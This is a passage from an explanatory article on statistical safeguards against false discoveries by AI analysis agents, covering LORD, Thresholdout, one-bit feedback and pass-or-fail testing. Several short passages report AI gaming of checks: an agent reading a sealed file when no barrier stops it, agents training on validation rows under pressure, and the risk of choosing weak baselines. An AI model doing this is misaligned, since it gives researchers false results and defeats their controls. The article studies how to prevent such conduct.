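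5. The software compares the p-value with the current LORD threshold, updates the error budget and returns the verdict. The agent can use that verdict when it proposes its next hypothesis, which goes to a different portion.

This arrangement combines the two designs, because exploration is free but every test on the sealed data draws on the error budget.

Each design makes up for a weakness in the other. LORD needs p-values that remain valid given the earlier results, and an agent that keeps testing one data set cannot supply them. An agent that runs each test on a separate portion of the data can, because no earlier verdict depended on the new rows. Each test on fresh rows must still be charged, because the risk of a false positive grows with the number of tests.

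Sargsyan verified part of the guarantee with proof-checking software. For thresholds that rise after a discovery, the verified theorem gives a guarantee close to Foster and Stine's, which is weaker than FDR control. FDR control itself still depends on Javanmard and Montanari's published proof, which applies here because using separate portions of the sealed data makes the p-values independent.

### Two case studies

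Sargsyan tried the system on the five wine-classifier improvements from the earlier LORD example, this time with real p-values. The table gives two p-values for each improvement, one from a t-test on cross-validation scores, which the harness originally used, and one from the permutation test on separate portions.

| Proposed improvement | t-test | Permutation test | LORD threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
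| RBF kernel | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.00134 |
| Feature scaling | 0.00004 | 0.250 | 0.00029 |
| Regularisation | 0.00006 | 1.000 | 0.00025 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.016 | 0.773 | 0.00021 |
| Feature selection | 0.00009 | 0.125 | 0.00017 |

The t-test produces three apparent discoveries and the permutation test none. The t-test is invalid here because it treats 30 overlapping rounds of cross-validation as 30 independent observations. In 4,000 simulated comparisons with no real difference, a t-test of this kind was significant at the 0.05 level 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the permutation test. LORD cannot correct for this because it assumes every p-value is valid.

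The three apparent discoveries may still be real. Sargsyan says that feature scaling does help on the wine data, so the valid test missed at least one real improvement because the portions were too small. If each prediction counts only as right or wrong, the test gives a p-value of 0.125 when the two models disagree on three examples and the new model is right on all three. Even if the new model were right every time, the two would have to disagree on at least 13 examples to pass the last threshold of 0.00017.

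The second case used an artificial data set of 6,000 points, with about 720 sealed examples for each of five hypotheses. Three of the proposed models were real improvements, and the system found all of them, with p-values of 0.00005, 0.0008 and 0.00005. The other two were linear models equivalent to the baseline. Both had a p-value of 1.00, so the system correctly did not report them.

This was an easy test because the real improvements were large and a model practically identical to the baseline is unlikely to produce a false positive. The order of the tests also helped. The improvement with a p-value of 0.0008 was tested second, when the threshold was 0.00163. It would have failed if it had been tested fourth, when the threshold was 0.00074.

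The harness also lets the agent's code define the baseline, so the agent could choose a very weak one and make any change look like an improvement. In a separate test of an operating-system barrier, which the two case studies did not use, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told to find the sealed file. Its code read the file in every usable run without the barrier and in none with it.

### What separate portions cost

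If a researcher divides the sealed data among m hypotheses, each portion holds about 1/m of the data, and the expected z-score falls by a factor of √m. In the trial with 1,600 participants, the real effect has an expected z-score of 2.83 in the sealed half. Dividing that half among five hypotheses lowers it to 1.26 in each portion.

| Five hypotheses on the sealed half | Chance of detecting the effect |
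|---|---|
| All submitted together, tested on the whole half with Bonferroni | 60% |
| One portion each, with Bonferroni | 10% |
| One portion each, at LORD's first threshold of 0.00134 | 3% |

An agent that can wait until all five hypotheses are ready should therefore submit them together. The sealed data would need 4,000 participants instead of 800 for every portion to have an expected z-score of 2.83.

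The researcher also has to choose the number of portions in advance. An agent with more hypotheses than portions has to stop testing when the portions run out, and one with fewer leaves some data unused. Once the harness has used a portion for a test, the agent can add it to the exploration data, because later tests use other rows.

### A holdout that answers with noise

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* instead uses all of the sealed data for every question, but the answers reveal very little. Its method, Thresholdout, accepts any question that assigns each row a number between 0 and 1 and asks for the average. To ask about a classifier's accuracy, for instance, the agent assigns 1 to every row the classifier gets right and 0 to the others.

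The researcher first sets a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B. The harness then handles each question as follows:

1. If the budget has run out, it refuses to answer.
2. It computes the average on the exploration data and on the sealed data, and takes the difference.
3. It compares the difference with T plus some random noise.
4. If the difference is smaller, it returns the exploration average, which the agent could compute for itself. The agent learns only that the two averages are close, and the budget stays the same.
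5. If the difference is larger, it returns the sealed average with a little noise added. The budget falls by one, and the harness draws part of the noise in the tolerance again.

Suppose Thresholdout has a tolerance of 0.0375 and a budget of 10. If a classifier is right on 81% of the exploration data and 80% of the sealed data, Thresholdout almost always returns 81% without a charge. If another is right on 90% of the exploration data but only 80% of the sealed data, it returns an answer close to 80%, which leaves nine such answers in the budget. Thresholdout therefore charges mainly for findings that fail to hold up, so an agent that explores carefully can keep asking questions long after one that keeps overfitting would have run out of answers.

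The noise is meant to hide individual rows. Without it, an agent could adjust a question slightly until the answer switched from the exploration average to the sealed one, and so work out the sealed average exactly. With enough noise, replacing any one row of the sealed data hardly changes the probability of any answer, a property called differential privacy. This property holds whatever the agent later does with the answers, so the agent cannot easily fit a hypothesis to the quirks of the sealed rows.

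For each question, the guarantee is that the sealed average lies within τ of the true value in the population with probability at least 1 − β, even though the agent chose the question after seeing earlier answers. One sufficient number of sealed rows is the larger of

2B / (σ × τ) and ln(6/β) / τ²

With a budget of 10, a noise level of 0.001, and both τ and β at 0.05, the first term is larger, at 400,000 rows. A noise level of 0.01 would reduce that to 40,000, but the noise in the comparison would then have a standard deviation of about 0.06, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.0375. The harness would therefore often count questions against the budget even when the averages agree. The paper also has a second formula that grows with the square root of the budget, but with these settings it gives a smaller number only for budgets above roughly 9,600.

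Testing each question on a separate portion of the sealed data would take about 740 rows per question for the same accuracy, by a standard bound. The 400,000 rows could therefore serve about 540 questions, with no added noise and no limit on disagreements. According to these formulas, Thresholdout saves data only if the agent asks more than about 540 questions and at most ten of them reveal a disagreement.

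The comparison is worse for tests of small effects. In the simulated job programme, a single test on 2,000 participants had 80% power to detect a rise in employment of 6.2 percentage points. With the same budget and relative noise, the formula gives a requirement of about 4 million participants to estimate that effect to within 6.2 points using Thresholdout. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer participants may be enough in practice. But the method cannot guarantee an error rate with only a few thousand rows. Sargsyan considered a reusable holdout and chose separate portions because their guarantee is exact.

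### One bit per submission

An agent also learns less if the harness gives shorter answers. Blum and Hardt's Ladder (2015) applied this idea to machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many models and adjust them to the scores they get back. It shows contestants the best score so far, rounded, and updates it only when a new model beats it.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus edit training code and submit models on eight data sets, which ranged from census records to image generation. (Bertran and Wu also worked on the earlier study of AI analysts with different personas.) After each submission, the agent received one bit of feedback, indicating only whether the new model had beaten the best one so far. In a second condition, the agent saw the full numerical score. The researchers measured overfitting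 on a third part of the data that no agent could query.

The agents with one-bit feedback did as well as the others or slightly better on all eight data sets, so one bit was enough to guide the search. But the agents with full scores did not overfit either. Their scores on the reused data stayed close to those on the untouched data throughout, in some cases over several hundred attempts. The experiment therefore can't show how much overfitting the restriction prevents.

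The single bit also makes it possible to prove a margin of error. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so an agent limited to 50 submissions and seven improvements can reach its seventh improvement through about 14 million different sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one particular model, which depends on the sealed data only through those answers. A correction for 14 million models therefore covers whatever the agent did. With 5,000 rows, the margin of error is 4.7 percentage points at the seventh improvement, compared with 2.4 at the first. A sharper calculation for classification tasks reduced the margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between reused and untouched data were at most 1.9 points.

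Bertran and colleagues think that agents overfit so little because good machine-learning strategies can be described briefly, and a short description has little room for the quirks of thousands of individual rows. To test this, they had another model compress each strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (word fragments), then gave the prompt to a new agent that had the training data but couldn't see the scores. In 38 of 41 cases, the new agent's model came within 5% of the original or beat it. With an empty prompt, agents did only about as well as on a first attempt.

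The agents did overfit when the researchers made it easy. In a stress test, the agents could open the validation data and were told to maximise their score on it at all costs, and some tasks used smaller or noisier data. The agents soon began to train on the validation rows. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on untouched data. Fresh agents given a 128-token prompt reproduced none of these 38 results, but they reproduced 58 of the other 64. Preventing agents from reading the validation rows seems to matter more than hiding the exact scores.

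### Do these results apply to hypothesis tests?

The finding that agents rarely overfit probably does not apply to hypothesis tests on small datasets. In the classification tasks, the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 rows, and large improvements were possible. On the gene-expression data, a first attempt was right about 57% of the time and the agent with one-bit feedback reached 75%, so an error of a point or two hardly matters. For the 205 restaurants in half of the minimum-wage data, the same general formula would give a margin of 12 percentage points at the first improvement and 23 at the seventh. Hypothesis tests also often concern an effect that may be zero, and if it is, there is no good strategy to find and the agent can only select from noise.

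The counting argument carries over, and *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proves it in a general form. Suppose the feedback can take N values, and an error has probability at most β for every analysis fixed in advance. Then the probability of that error for an analysis chosen after seeing the feedback is at most N × β. The error can be a false positive or a misleading accuracy score.

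Suppose an agent may submit up to ten tests on the sealed half of the trial with 1,600 participants. The harness returns only "pass" or "fail", and the agent stops at its first success. Whenever the agent chooses another test, every earlier result has been "fail", so the exploration data alone determine which ten tests it would run if none passed. It could have listed them all at the start. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests is therefore enough, even though the agent chose each test after learning the previous result.

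If the agent may continue after a success, there are more possible sequences of tests, because a success on the second test may lead to a different fourth test than a success on the third. With two successes allowed, the agent has 10 possible tests before its first success and 45 after it, and the correction has to cover all 55. The table shows the power for an effect with an expected z-score of 2.83 in the sealed half.

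| Successes allowed in ten submissions | Possible tests | Required z-score | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.81 | 51% |
| 2 | 55 | 3.32 | 31% |
| 3 | 175 | 3.63 | 21% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 4.06 | 11% |

Splitting the sealed half into ten portions, with a Bonferroni correction, would detect the same effect only about 3% of the time. For a small data set, reusing all the sealed rows with pass-or-fail answers is clearly better, even if the agent may continue after every success.

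The correction is valid only if the harness returns nothing except whether each test passed. A p-value, an estimate or a remark that the test nearly passed would create many more possible histories. The researcher also has to fix the number of submissions and successes before the first test. After the last test, the harness can publish the estimates and p-values in full.

### Machine-written hypotheses with cheap data

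Some agents study things that can produce new data on demand. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for unintended changes after developers modify a language model. The system groups prompts by topic and collects answers from the original and modified models. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ.

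A cheaper model then tests the hypothesis on answers to held-out prompts. It receives the hypothesis and one answer at a time, without a label showing which model wrote the answer, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model. If the ratings separate the two models better than chance, the hypothesis has support. Finally, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sets the threshold for the whole list of hypotheses at a false discovery rate (FDR) of 5%.

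The system can also optionally feed results back during the search. Pope and colleagues use SAFFRON, the online rule that charges only for large p-values, to decide which hypotheses count as provisional discoveries, because Benjamini–Hochberg needs the full list of p-values. After every ten provisional discoveries, a language model summarises their themes and prompts GPT-5 to look for something different. Held-out results therefore influence later hypotheses. This does little harm as long as each new hypothesis concerns a different group of prompts, because it then has its own held-out answers, similar to the separate portions in Sargsyan's system. If the system writes several hypotheses for the same group, they share held-out data and the problem returns.

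The results suggest that the system does not readily report differences that don't exist. One modified model was trained to forget the Harry Potter books. On prompts about personality and values, none of its 135 hypotheses passed, whereas about seven would pass a fixed threshold of 0.05 by chance if all of them were false. On a different set of prompts, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the modified model gave vaguer or less accurate completions. For a model with much broader changes, 108 of the 135 hypotheses on personality and values passed.

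Results from one set of prompts deserve more caution. The set contained only 817 questions in 15 groups, or about 54 per group, so the researchers generated 20 to 100 answers to each question. They kept all the answers to a question on the same side of the split, which prevents leaks. But answers to the same question resemble each other, and if the test treats them as independent, its p-values will be too small.

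Generating and testing one hypothesis cost about $0.09 on average, so a researcher can afford to make up for a stricter threshold by collecting more data. Suppose a random answer from the original model truly gets a higher rating than one from the modified model 62% of the time, instead of 50%. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes 144 ratings at a threshold of 0.05 and 412 at a threshold of 0.05/135, by the approximation that Pope and colleagues use for planning. Correcting for 135 hypotheses therefore requires less than three times as many ratings per hypothesis.

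### New data for every round

If the researcher can collect a new sample for each round, they can show the agent every earlier result in full, because the new rows are independent of everything it has seen. Bertran and colleagues also suggest using data collected after the model's training cutoff, since the model may have memorized older public data.

Repeated tests on sealed data still require a correction, which is expensive when the data come from human participants. With a Bonferroni correction for ten rounds, each round needs about 1.7 times as many participants as a single test at 0.05 to keep 80% power. Ten rounds on new samples therefore need 17 times as many participants as one test. If the agent can accept pass-or-fail answers and stop at its first success, one sealed sample 1.7 times the size needed for a single test can be used for all ten rounds.
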